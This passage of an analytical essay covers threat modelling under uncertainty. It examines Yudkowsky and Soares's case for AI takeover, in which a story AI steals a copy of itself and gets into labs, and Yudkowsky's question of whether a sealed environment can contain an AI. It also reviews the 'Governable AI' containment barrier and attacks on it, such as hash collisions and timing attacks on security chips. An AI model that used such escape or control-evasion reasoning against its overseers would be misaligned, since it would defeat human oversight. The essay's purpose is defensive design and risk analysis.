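A later experiment produced a radio by accident. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes a genetic algorithm that had to connect ten transistors into an oscillator, a circuit that generates a steady signal, in this case at 25,000 hertz. Ten of the 20 runs succeeded. But some circuits scored well without oscillating steadily, because they picked up and amplified radio signals from nearby computers, using the tracks on the circuit board as an aerial. Some of the working oscillators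 stopped when somebody disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby workbench.

Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could hardly have produced the radio, because programmers include only the influences they think are relevant. They simulated an oscillator with all the stray electrical effects they expected to find in the real one, and the simulated version failed to oscillate. People who write threat models leave things out in the same way, and may write that a computer has no radio because there isn't one on the parts list.

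Both experiments relied on radio and electromagnetic coupling, which engineers already understood. Both programs had thousands of attempts on real hardware, with a score after each. An attacker who can't practise on the target would find this kind of search much harder, and a trick tuned to one chip may fail on another. The experiments show that even a crude search can find unintended routes, but not that an AI could send messages out of a sealed computer, since the evolved radio could only receive.

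### Easy calls and hard calls

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the institute's president, use the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a superintelligence, an AI better than people at almost every mental task, would wipe out humanity if anyone built it with anything like today's methods. Quirk's *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* quotes their guess that it would use "weird technology that we didn't even think was possible", as guns must have seemed impossible to the Aztecs. They consider predicting the weapon a "hard call" but predicting humanity's defeat an "easy call". AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) reports their comparison with the chess program Stockfish. Anyone can predict that Stockfish will beat a human, even without knowing which moves it will play.

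The comparison with Stockfish supports a weaker conclusion than the one Yudkowsky and Soares draw. People expect Stockfish to win from an equal start because it has beaten so many opponents that way. Even a perfect player can't win with only a king left, so the result depends on the position as well as on skill. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, similarly objects that intelligence is not the same as power. In the book's story, an AI steals a copy of itself and gets into biology laboratories, and better security could make both steps harder. There could also be billions of other capable AI agents by then, some on humanity's side. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people wouldn't know how to keep those agents loyal.

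Some easy calls have been right. The book's examples include a 2006 prediction that a superintelligence could work out how carefully chosen proteins fold. By 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which was nothing like a superintelligence, could do this for a great many proteins. But Yudkowsky and Soares chose their examples with hindsight, and they admit that easy calls can fail. In 1972, anyone would have predicted that the flight attendant Vesna Vulović would die when her aircraft broke up at about 10,000 metres, but she survived.

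### Exploratory engineering

Molecular manufacturing is a good test of how far people can see ahead, because its supporters have published detailed calculations for machines that nobody can build. The American engineer Eric Drexler described it in *Nanosystems* (1992). Tiny machines would hold reactive molecules and press them against a workpiece at chosen points, building diamond and other strong materials with every atom in place. Drexler wanted products that were both strong and finely detailed. According to the Foresight Institute, which promotes the technology, living things are complex but are made of weak materials, while products made of strong materials are far coarser.

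Drexler's method, exploratory engineering, is to look for a design that known physics allows, even if nobody can make it yet, and to leave wide margins for whatever is uncertain. The designer can choose the version that is easiest to analyse, because the aim is only to show that something of the kind could work. For example, Drexler considered computers made of sliding diamond rods because they were easier to analyse in 1992 than electronic ones.

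Robert Freitas used the same approach in 1998 to design an artificial red blood cell, a hollow sphere a thousandth of a millimetre across. He calculated that its diamond or corundum shell could withstand 100,000 atmospheres of pressure, but his design used only 1,000. At that pressure, it would deliver 236 times as much oxygen as the same volume of natural cells. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, concedes that this exact design might well fail. But such a large improvement suggests that evolution stopped far short of what is possible.

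Exploratory engineering has worked before. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) gives the example of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who showed in 1903 that rockets could reach space, 41 years before one did. He derived the equation that was later central to the argument about the V-2. It implies that a rocket burning hydrogen and oxygen must weigh about 12 times as much at launch as when its fuel runs out to reach Earth's escape velocity of 11.2 kilometres a second. A gunpowder rocket would have to weigh 73,000 times as much, even with a generous exhaust speed of one kilometre a second. Epoch AI admits that it picked successes to make its point and that the failures might look much worse.

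A cautious design can show that something is possible, but it doesn't reliably show the limit of what is possible. Freitas once calculated how fast self-replicating machines could spread and took the answer as the maximum. The book's supplement reports that his figure was too low because he had relied on a false assumption in *Nanosystems* that made the machines' radiation shielding too heavy.

### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

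Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that Drexler's machines could never work. He reasoned that a machine would need several tiny fingers to control all the atoms around the site of a reaction. The fingers would also be made of atoms, so they would be too fat to fit. They would be too sticky as well, because an atom would often bond to a finger and not come off where it should.

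Drexler replied that he had never proposed fingers. His machines would carry one reactive molecule at a time to its target, and the ribosomes that build proteins in living cells already guide reactions without fingers. In an exchange that *Chemical & Engineering News* published in 2003, Smalley accepted that enzymes and ribosomes do precise chemistry, but pointed out that they work in water and can't make materials such as steel or silicon crystals. Drexler answered that his machines would work without water and rely on mechanical positioning. Smalley objected that pushing two molecules together doesn't determine how they will react.

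Some of the quarrel was about claims that Drexler disowned. According to notes of his conversation with the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (2015), he distinguished his proposal in *Nanosystems* from the ideas in his earlier popular book, *Engines of Creation*. He said that building things literally "atom by atom" was an inaccurate popularisation, and that his proposal didn't include a universal machine that could make any possible object.

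The objection about fingers resembles Lord Cherwell's case against the V-2, since both ruled out a design that the other side wasn't using. Smalley's last point was stronger, that the existence of ribosomes, which are molecular machines that build proteins in water, doesn't prove that dry machines can build diamond.

A committee of the US National Research Council examined the question in 2006 and sided with neither man. It found that theorists could calculate how such systems might perform, but that nobody could reliably predict which reactions they would eventually carry out, or their speed, error rate and energy efficiency. Nor could anyone predict which line of research would work best. The committee recommended funding experiments that would connect the theory to measurable results.

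A rough calculation shows why speed and errors matter. Drexler envisaged devices that could each perform more than a million operations per second. At a million operations per second, a device that placed one atom per operation would need 1.6 billion years to make a gram of diamond, which contains about 5 × 10²² atoms. If the devices could copy themselves, 50 doublings would produce about 10¹⁵ of them, enough to make the gram in less than a minute. But if one placement in a million went wrong, the gram would contain about 50 million billion misplaced atoms.

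Researchers have been able to position single atoms with a microscope tip since 1989, but nobody has built a factory like Drexler's, and the 2006 finding still seems about right. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares guess that a superintelligence could develop the technology, because they think it is mostly a design problem. They add that this guess isn't critical to their argument. In the book's *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, they call the exact technologies in their story speculative, but consider it "an easier call" that a superintelligence would come close to the physical limits.

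In July 2026 Epoch AI complained that people had thought a lot about how capable AI might become, but very little about how difficult particular inventions would be. It proposed choosing one technology, stating what the AI can do, and estimating how long the work would take. It knew of only one public attempt, by Damon Binder, who designed a simple solar power system that abundant robot labour could double in size within weeks.

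Such studies would still leave part of the question open. If a billion AIs as good as the best human experts could develop molecular manufacturing within a few years, a billion smarter ones surely could too. But a finding that the expert-level AIs couldn't do it wouldn't rule out that smarter ones could.

### Waiting for results

Even a sound design has to be tested in the real world. In a discussion in the newsletter Understanding AI, one participant points out that a million fast-thinking AIs could design a rocket much sooner than people could, but somebody would still have to build and test it. *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, accepts part of this objection. It illustrates the limit with a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours of riding a horse to the shop and back. A car ten times as fast would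 cut the travel to 12 minutes, but the whole trip would still take 72 minutes. Even instant travel would leave the hour of shopping, so the trip would be only three times as fast.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a better thinker needs fewer experiments and can run more of them at once. Einstein's theory of gravity, for example, explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had already measured. They also cite the Human Genome Project, whose scientists kept improving their methods and finished the planned 15 years of work two years early. Those improvements saved only 13 per cent of the time, so the project shows that people can ease a bottleneck but gives little support to the idea that thinking can remove one.

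How much thinking can replace experiments depends on the subject, and mathematics needs no laboratory. Kraus notes that the AI in the book's story can solve the Riemann hypothesis, which was perhaps the most important open problem in mathematics, before it invents microscopic factories. AI helped to prove the hypothesis in November 2026, but nothing like the factories has followed. The few weeks since then are far too short to test the story, but we would expect this order if the need for physical experiments is a real constraint.

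Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* adds that some complex systems, such as markets and ecosystems, resist prediction by anyone. In weather forecasting, for example, if errors double every two days, measuring today's weather 1,000 times more precisely extends the forecast by only about 20 days. This is a good argument that no AI could foresee everything, but an attacker seldom needs to. A thermostat keeps a room at 20°C without predicting the weather, by measuring the temperature and responding. An AI that could act repeatedly and watch the results might likewise steer events it couldn't forecast.

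Vermeer and Heitzenrater, researchers at the American policy institute RAND, argue in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards* that a superintelligence would still have to obey the limits of computation, information theory and physics. They are right that it wouldn't be omnipotent, but an invention can obey every law of physics and still surprise people, as the cooled surface at Stanford did.

### What unknown options can justify

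The possibility of unknown inventions gives a defender very little guidance. Nobody can design a defence against a weapon that nobody has described, and the possibility of such a weapon counts equally against every defence. Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that details matter because slightly different stories of an AI takeover call for different research and different policies. The strict controls on computer chips that Yudkowsky and Soares propose depend on specific beliefs, for example that the danger will come from a single AI that other systems can't monitor or counter. Strong uncontainability doesn't establish any of those beliefs, and it doesn't make molecular manufacturing or any other invention more likely to work.

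The difficulty of predicting what a far more capable AI could invent is a reason to distrust anyone who is nearly certain that it can't escape. Yudkowsky asks what probability anyone could reasonably give, under the best conditions, that a sealed computing environment has contained an AI, and whether it is closer to 20 or to 80 per cent. He offers no calculation, so neither figure should go into a threat model as a finding. But an engineer who claims 99.99 per cent has to explain how the estimate allows for escape routes that nobody has thought of.

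### A proof against infinite intelligence

*Governable AI* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) makes an even stronger claim, that an AI with "infinite intelligence" couldn't break its proposed barrier as long as certain assumptions hold. In the main example, an AI drives a car but has no direct access to the controls. A simple program on a separate computer checks each command the AI sends and replaces any that break the safety rules. The program and the rules have digital signatures, and the computer refuses to load either one if anybody has altered it. The signing keys never leave special chips.

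Much of this is sensible engineering, since a small checking program is far easier to verify than a large AI model. In one experiment, GPT-4o-mini, a fairly weak model, had to find its way across small maps. On the largest, a seven-by-seven grid, it succeeded 10 per cent of the time alone and every time with the checker, which rejected illegal moves and made it try again. This shows that the checker can correct accidental mistakes. Wang and colleagues rely on a list of nine attack paths and a formal proof for their claim about a brilliant attacker.

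They reason that cryptography protects the system however intelligent the attacker is, if its assumptions are true and the keys stay secret, and that the attacker can then only try every key. By their estimate, finding a 256-bit key this way would take about 6 × 10⁴⁷ years even if everyone on Earth contributed a 128-core processor. But nobody has proved the assumptions that factoring and elliptic-curve problems are hard, and an AI of infinite intelligence would be the adversary most likely to find a shortcut.

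Even published methods are much faster than trying every key. Two of the three signature systems that Wang and colleagues mention use elliptic curves. The same processors could break a 256-bit curve in roughly 3.5 billion years using the long-established method. That margin is still comfortable, but the discoveries that AI companies reported in December 2026 may have reduced it for some curves.

The proof also treats a practical difficulty as an impossibility. A signature covers a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file, and the proof assumes that two different files never have the same hash. There are far more possible files than hashes, so many files must share one. Cryptographers assume only that nobody can find two files that do. In 2004, researchers learned how to find such pairs for MD5, a widely used hash function. Whoever wrote the Flame spyware later used this weakness to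 forge a certificate that made it look like genuine Microsoft software.

Wang and colleagues exclude physical attacks, such as a robot soldering a wire from the AI to the car's controls. They include software attacks on hardware, but say the security chips can protect themselves. In 2019 researchers recovered signing keys that had never left the hardware from two security components of this general kind, one from Intel and one from STMicroelectronics, by timing how long each took to produce signatures.

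The most important assumption here is that people can write rules which, if fully enforced, keep critical systems safe. This may be reasonable for an AI that drives a car, because the controls allow only a few kinds of action and the rules can cover speed, steering and distance. An AI that designs machines or medicines would be much harder to check, because people would need rules for judging its blueprints. An eleventh-century inspector with orders to stop anything that could cool a house would have approved the design for an air conditioner, because he could not have told from it that the machine cools air.

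## How should defences be designed when feasibility is uncertain?

A designer who can't tell which attacks are possible can still work out which attacks must be impossible for a defence to work. This shows where a wrong assumption would do the most damage, and so where it is worth adding a wider safety margin or a second layer, or making the defence easier to replace.

### Finding the assumptions

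Protocol verifiers are programs that check whether a protocol, a set of rules for exchanging messages, is secure under a given list of assumptions. They can confirm that three assumptions are enough without showing that two would be enough. *Trust a Few* (Mittal and Thakkar, 2026) describes a way to find the smallest sufficient sets. The method collects the attacks that would work without any assumptions, notes which assumptions would stop each one, and looks for the smallest sets that stop them all.

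In their main example, computer B wants to know that computer A is present. B sends a random number, and A signs it with a private key and returns it. The designer might assume that A's key is secret, that B's key is secret and that B never repeats a number. A thief who has A's key can forge the reply, and if B repeats a number, an eavesdropper can replay A's earlier reply. The assumptions that A's key is secret and that B never repeats a number are enough to rule out every attack, so the check doesn't depend on B's key.

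Anyone can do the same exercise by hand for an ordinary defence. Suppose a company changes a supplier's bank details only after the supplier has emailed a request and a clerk has confirmed it by calling the phone number on file. The company wants to be sure it never pays a fraudster.

| Attack | Assumptions that would each stop it |
|---|---|
| A fraudster fakes the email, and the clerk skips the call | Nobody can fake the supplier's email; clerks always call |
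| A fraudster gets the number on file changed, then fakes the email | Nobody can fake the supplier's email; the number on file is right |
| An insider edits the payment records directly | Nobody can edit the records without permission |

Every sufficient set includes control of the payment records, so the company should look at those first. It also needs either email that nobody can fake, or clerks who always call and a correct number to call. The same table shows the strongest adversaries the company can survive, including one that can fake any email but can't mislead the clerk or tamper with the records. The telephone call adds a second layer, but if the supplier's telephone service runs through its email account, one stolen password defeats both.

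This exercise finds only the assumptions that matter for attacks on the list. Automated verifiers search only for the kinds of attack their model allows. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) studied cryptographic schemes that let a company prove to an auditor that a secret AI model is accurate without revealing the model. They found that several designers had overlooked the assumption that the company does not see the auditor's test data before committing to a model. The proof is sound, but it covers only the test data. A dishonest company that sees the data beforehand can train a model that scores over 99 per cent in the audit and under 30 per cent on fresh examples of the same kind. Six of the nine published schemes they examined were at least partly vulnerable. Auditors can remove the assumption by choosing the test data after the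 company has committed to a model.

### Margins

CIRG, the panel that assessed Anthropic's lattice attack in November 2026, recommended several precautions even though the attack is impractical. One was to use the highest security level each application can support. The NSA already requires this for national security systems, according to iTnews' *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration*.

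A security margin is good protection against steady progress in attacks. If attacks remove three bits of security a year, a system with 60 bits to spare will last 20 years. The cr.yp.to blog describes a 2010 proposal to use 256-dimensional lattices, which its designers thought would take about 2¹⁵⁰ operations to break. Many papers each removed a few bits from that figure, and newer systems had to use much larger lattices. Two more improvements in the attacks appeared in late 2025.

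AES has kept its margin for longer. Attacks had reached seven of its 10 to 14 rounds by 2013 and have got no further since, according to Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026).

Margins make systems slower and take up space. *Post-Quantum Cryptography for Engineers* (Banerjee, Reddy.K and colleagues) gives the public key size as 1,568 bytes in the strongest version of ML-KEM and 800 bytes in the weakest. A laptop user would not notice the difference, but it might matter for a battery-powered sensor with a slow radio link. Margins also don't help against an attack that avoids the extra work. The Germans gave Enigma more plugboard cables, but the bombes' method bypassed them, and no usable key would have been long enough to save SIKE.

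### Layers and shared causes

A second layer of defence can protect against an unexpected capability if it depends on something different from the first. Suppose one layer has a 5 per cent chance of failing and another has a 10 per cent chance. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5 per cent.

If there is also a 2 per cent chance of something that defeats both layers at once, such as a flaw in the computer that runs them, the chance of losing both becomes 2 per cent plus 0.5 per cent of the remaining 98 per cent, or 2.49 per cent. The shared cause accounts for four-fifths of that. The table shows what different improvements would achieve.

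| Design | Chance that every layer fails |
|---|---|
| Two layers, no shared cause | 0.50% |
| Two layers, 2% shared cause | 2.49% |
| Same, with each layer's own chance of failure halved | 2.12% |
| Same as the second row, plus a third layer that fails 10% of the time | 2.05% |
| Same as the second row, with the shared cause halved | 1.50% |

The second layer is still worth having, because the better layer alone would fail 6.9 per cent of the time. But once there are two, finding and reducing what they have in common helps more than adding a third.

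Hybrid encryption is the best-known current example, and CIRG recommends it. Two computers agree on one secret using an elliptic curve, usually X25519, and on another using ML-KEM. They derive the encryption key from both secrets, so an eavesdropper has to break both methods. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, uses hybrids partly in case someone unexpectedly breaks ML-KEM, according to its *Post-quantum cryptography (PQC)*. Schneier on Security's *Lattice-Based Cryptosystems and Quantum Cryptanalysis* (2024) recommended them for the same reason after Chen's mistaken attack.

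The older layer, X25519, adds very little overhead. The middle version of ML-KEM sends a 1,184-byte key one way and a 1,088-byte reply the other, and X25519 adds 32 bytes to each, which is under 3 per cent. Some engineers still want a standard for ML-KEM alone. On the cr.yp.to blog, Daniel Bernstein compares the older layer to a seatbelt and objects to throwing it away. He points out that most software for ML-KEM has needed patches against timing attacks, which can succeed even if its mathematics is sound. Bernstein has the better argument because the overhead is so small, although very small devices may not have the resources to run both layers.

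The older layer may now offer less protection than it did. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the systems, but said that NIST's post-quantum standards were unaffected. If X25519 is among the weakened systems, it would still stop an attacker who has found a bug in ML-KEM software but doesn't know the new method. However, it couldn't be relied on to protect a secret for decades.

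Both layers could instead be post-quantum, for example ML-KEM combined with HQC, which relies on error-correcting codes. NIST had selected HQC but had not finished its standard when Banerjee and colleagues wrote. CIRG wants standards bodies to prioritise a wider range of designs, even less efficient ones, so that engineers have more to combine.

Both layers of a hybrid can also fail together, because they usually run on the same computer and take random numbers from the same source. The security consultant John Strand told Infosecurity Magazine that attackers very rarely attack the cryptography itself and target its implementation instead. If so, a company that has adopted a hybrid should worry more about the software around it than about finding a third mathematical problem on which to base another layer.

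Layers add protection only if the attacker has to defeat all of them. In the earlier example without a shared cause, the chance of failure rises from 0.5 to 14.5 per cent if defeating either layer is enough. Banerjee and colleagues describe how this can happen when a company signs documents with an RSA key and an ML-DSA key together, but also uses the RSA key alone elsewhere. An attacker can then remove the ML-DSA signature and present the document as signed with RSA alone. The researchers recommend creating new keys for every hybrid.

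### Replacing a defence quickly

Agility is the ability to replace a defence quickly when the assumption behind it fails. Designers can build it in without guessing which assumption that will be. CIRG recommends designing systems so that engineers can replace one scheme without rebuilding everything around it.

The work starts with an inventory, because an organisation can't replace cryptography it doesn't know it has. Banerjee and colleagues advise programmers to look for algorithms written directly into software and turn them into settings. This can take years if every application and device comes with its own cryptography. A US government memo of June 2026 gives agencies until 2035 to finish, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*. NIST has since promised a faster timetable. Anthropic and OpenAI, which know the weaknesses, now plan to finish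 their own migrations in the first half of 2027 instead of several years later.

Agility depends partly on the equipment buyers choose. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports that the NSA wants systems to have spare processing power and memory for later algorithms. A device just powerful enough for today's cryptography is cheaper, but it may have to be scrapped when the algorithms change. Spare memory won't help with keys fixed in hardware. The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026) reports the NSA's warning that such keys may be hard to update.

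Agility can also create new weaknesses. If a server accepts both the old and the new encryption, an attacker may be able to make it use the old one, so the NSA tells organisations to switch old settings off after an upgrade. An attacker who can forge the signature on an update can also use the update system to install their own software, so the signature that protects updates should be the first to change.

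### Detection, recovery and deletion

The NSA advises isolating systems that can't be upgraded in time and monitoring their traffic for weak cryptography. Dividing a network into separate parts also limits what an intruder can reach. This takes staff time and makes ordinary work less convenient, but unlike a longer key, it can help against a break-in by any method.

A bank can notice fraudulent payments, but detection fails when an attack leaves no trace, as when a spy decrypts recorded traffic on a computer in another country. Recovery fails when the owner can't replace what was stolen. Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography* gives the example of a bank that sends new customers' passport photographs and face scans to an identity-checking company. An attacker who records that traffic may be able to read it years later, and the bank can't replace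 a customer's face as it would a stolen password.

The bank might avoid much of this problem by keeping less data. For example, it could check the passport at a branch and record that the customer passed, without ever sending or storing a scan. The strength of the encryption would then no longer matter for that customer. However, the bank can't recheck a scan it doesn't have, and the law may require it to keep one. Deleting a scan also doesn't remove copies that somebody else has already made.

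### Preparing too much

A planner who applied every remedy to every assumption would soon run out of money. In a 2010 essay on worst-case thinking, Bruce Schneier objected that it considers only one side of a decision. People can imagine a disaster from building a nuclear power station and another from not building it, so someone who demands proof that a disaster is impossible can argue for either choice. He had earlier coined "movie-plot threat" for a vivid, specific attack, such as terrorists spreading anthrax from crop dusters. Guarding against one such plot wastes effort if the attackers choose another, so he preferred to spend on investigation and emergency response, which help against many plots.

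The computer scientist James Mickens made a related point as a joke in 2014. He divided adversaries into Mossad, the Israeli intelligence agency, and everyone else. A good password and some care with email will probably be enough against everyone else. But Mossad will kill you despite your encryption, he wrote, by replacing your telephone with a piece of uranium in the same shape.

Mickens is right that a precaution is worthless against an adversary who can easily bypass it. But many adversaries fall between his two groups, and as attacks get cheaper, the less capable group can use attacks that once only the more capable group could. Opening a high-security electronic safe in seconds sounded like work for a spy agency until two researchers did it with a hobbyist computer.

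Governments have over-prepared on a much larger scale. Herbert Lin's *Thoughts on Threat Assessment in Cyberspace* explains how analysts exaggerate a threat when they have little information. They assume that the enemy has every weapon it could have, that each works as well as possible and that nobody makes a mistake. Because they know their own side, they assume only average performance from it, so an evenly matched enemy will always look stronger. Real attackers make mistakes. A faulty random number generator slowed the Slammer worm in 2003, although it still infected more than 90 per cent of vulnerable computers within ten minutes.

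Looking for better information can be a cheaper response to uncertainty than adding another layer of defence. In 1967 President Lyndon Johnson said that satellite photographs had shown American guesses about enemy missiles to be "way off", and that "We were building things that we didn't need to build." He put the value of this knowledge at ten times what the country had spent on its whole space programme, which was an exaggeration.

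False alarms also take up attention. *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026) describes the rumours that spread in the days before Anthropic published its lattice papers. People even took the existence of CIRG, which cryptographers had formed to give calm advice, as evidence of a catastrophe. Knodel was right that the lattice attack did not justify the panic. But the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI had found elsewhere were real, and a planner who had learned from the false alarm to ignore such news would have missed them.

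### What a hedge is worth

A hedge is a precaution against an assumption being false. It is worth buying, on average, if

C < p × s × L

where C is its cost, p is the chance that the assumption fails before the owner can replace the defence, L is the loss if that happens, and s is the share of such losses that the hedge would prevent. The estimate of p should allow for a mistake in the argument that the defence is safe. For secrets, the period also has to include the years for which they stay sensitive, as in Mosca's inequality.

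Suppose a company is about to install 100,000 electricity meters that will last 15 years. Each meter checks the signature on its software updates, using a method fixed in its hardware. Anyone who learned to forge that signature could wreck all the meters, which would cost $150 each to replace, or $15 million in total. For $4 a meter, or $400,000, the company can make each meter also require a second signature based on different mathematics. It thinks the first signature has a 1 per cent chance of failing each year. Because the two signatures could fail together, it expects the second to prevent only 80 per cent of the losses.

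The chance of at least one failure in 15 years is 1 − 0.99¹⁵, or about 14 per cent. Multiplying this by 80 per cent and $15 million gives $1.68 million, so the extra signature is worth about four times its cost. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

| Change to the example | Value of the extra signature | Cost | Worth buying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.68 million | $0.4 million | Yes |
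| It costs twice as much | $1.68 million | $0.8 million | Yes |
| It prevents only 40% of losses | $0.84 million | $0.4 million | Yes |
| Yearly chance of failure is 0.1% | $0.18 million | $0.4 million | No |
| The company can replace the original signature within a year | $0.12 million | $0.4 million | No |

The company can probably find out the cost to within a few per cent, and doubling it would not change the decision. The yearly chance of failure matters far more, because reasonable people could disagree about it by a factor of ten or more. The time needed for replacement also matters far more, and the company can control it. The estimated loss could also be badly wrong. If wrecked meters caused a blackout that cost $150 million, the extra signature would be worth buying even if the yearly chance of failure were 0.1 per cent.

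The formula also gives a break-even point. The extra signature pays for itself if p is above $400,000 ÷ (80 per cent of $15 million), or about 3.3 per cent over 15 years. The company only has to judge whether p is above that threshold, so it doesn't need to settle whether the chance is 5 per cent or 30 per cent.

### When nobody can estimate the probability

When nobody can say even that much, a planner can list several possible futures and look for a choice that does tolerably well in all of them. One method is to calculate each option's regret in each future, which is how much worse it turns out than the best choice for that future, and to pick the option whose largest regret is smallest.

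Suppose the company could instead pay $15 a meter for hardware that accepts a completely new signature system. If a signature failed, the company would suffer $1 million of damage before it finished the change. The figures below are total costs in millions of dollars.

| Choice | Original signature holds | Only the original fails | Both signature methods fail | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
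| Do nothing | 0 | 15 | 15 | 14.6 |
| Add the extra signature | 0.4 | 0.4 | 15.4 | 12.9 |
| Buy replaceable hardware | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.1 |

Replaceable hardware has by far the smallest maximum regret, but only because the table includes a future in which both methods fail. Without that column, the extra signature would be the better choice, with a regret of zero in one future and $0.4 million in the other. Comparing maximum regrets requires no probabilities, but it gives a far-fetched future as much influence as a likely one. Anyone who can add a column to the table can change the answer, which is a version of Schneier's objection to worst-case thinking.

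A planner can check for this by calculating how likely the decisive future would have to be to justify the choice. Replaceable hardware costs $1.1 million more than the extra signature if nothing fails, and saves $12.9 million if both methods fail, so it is cheaper on average only if the chance of both failing is at least about 8 per cent. The company's earlier figures imply a chance of about 3 per cent, which makes the extra signature cheaper on average. But if a $15 million loss would bankrupt the company, it might reasonably buy the replaceable hardware and treat the difference as an insurance premium.
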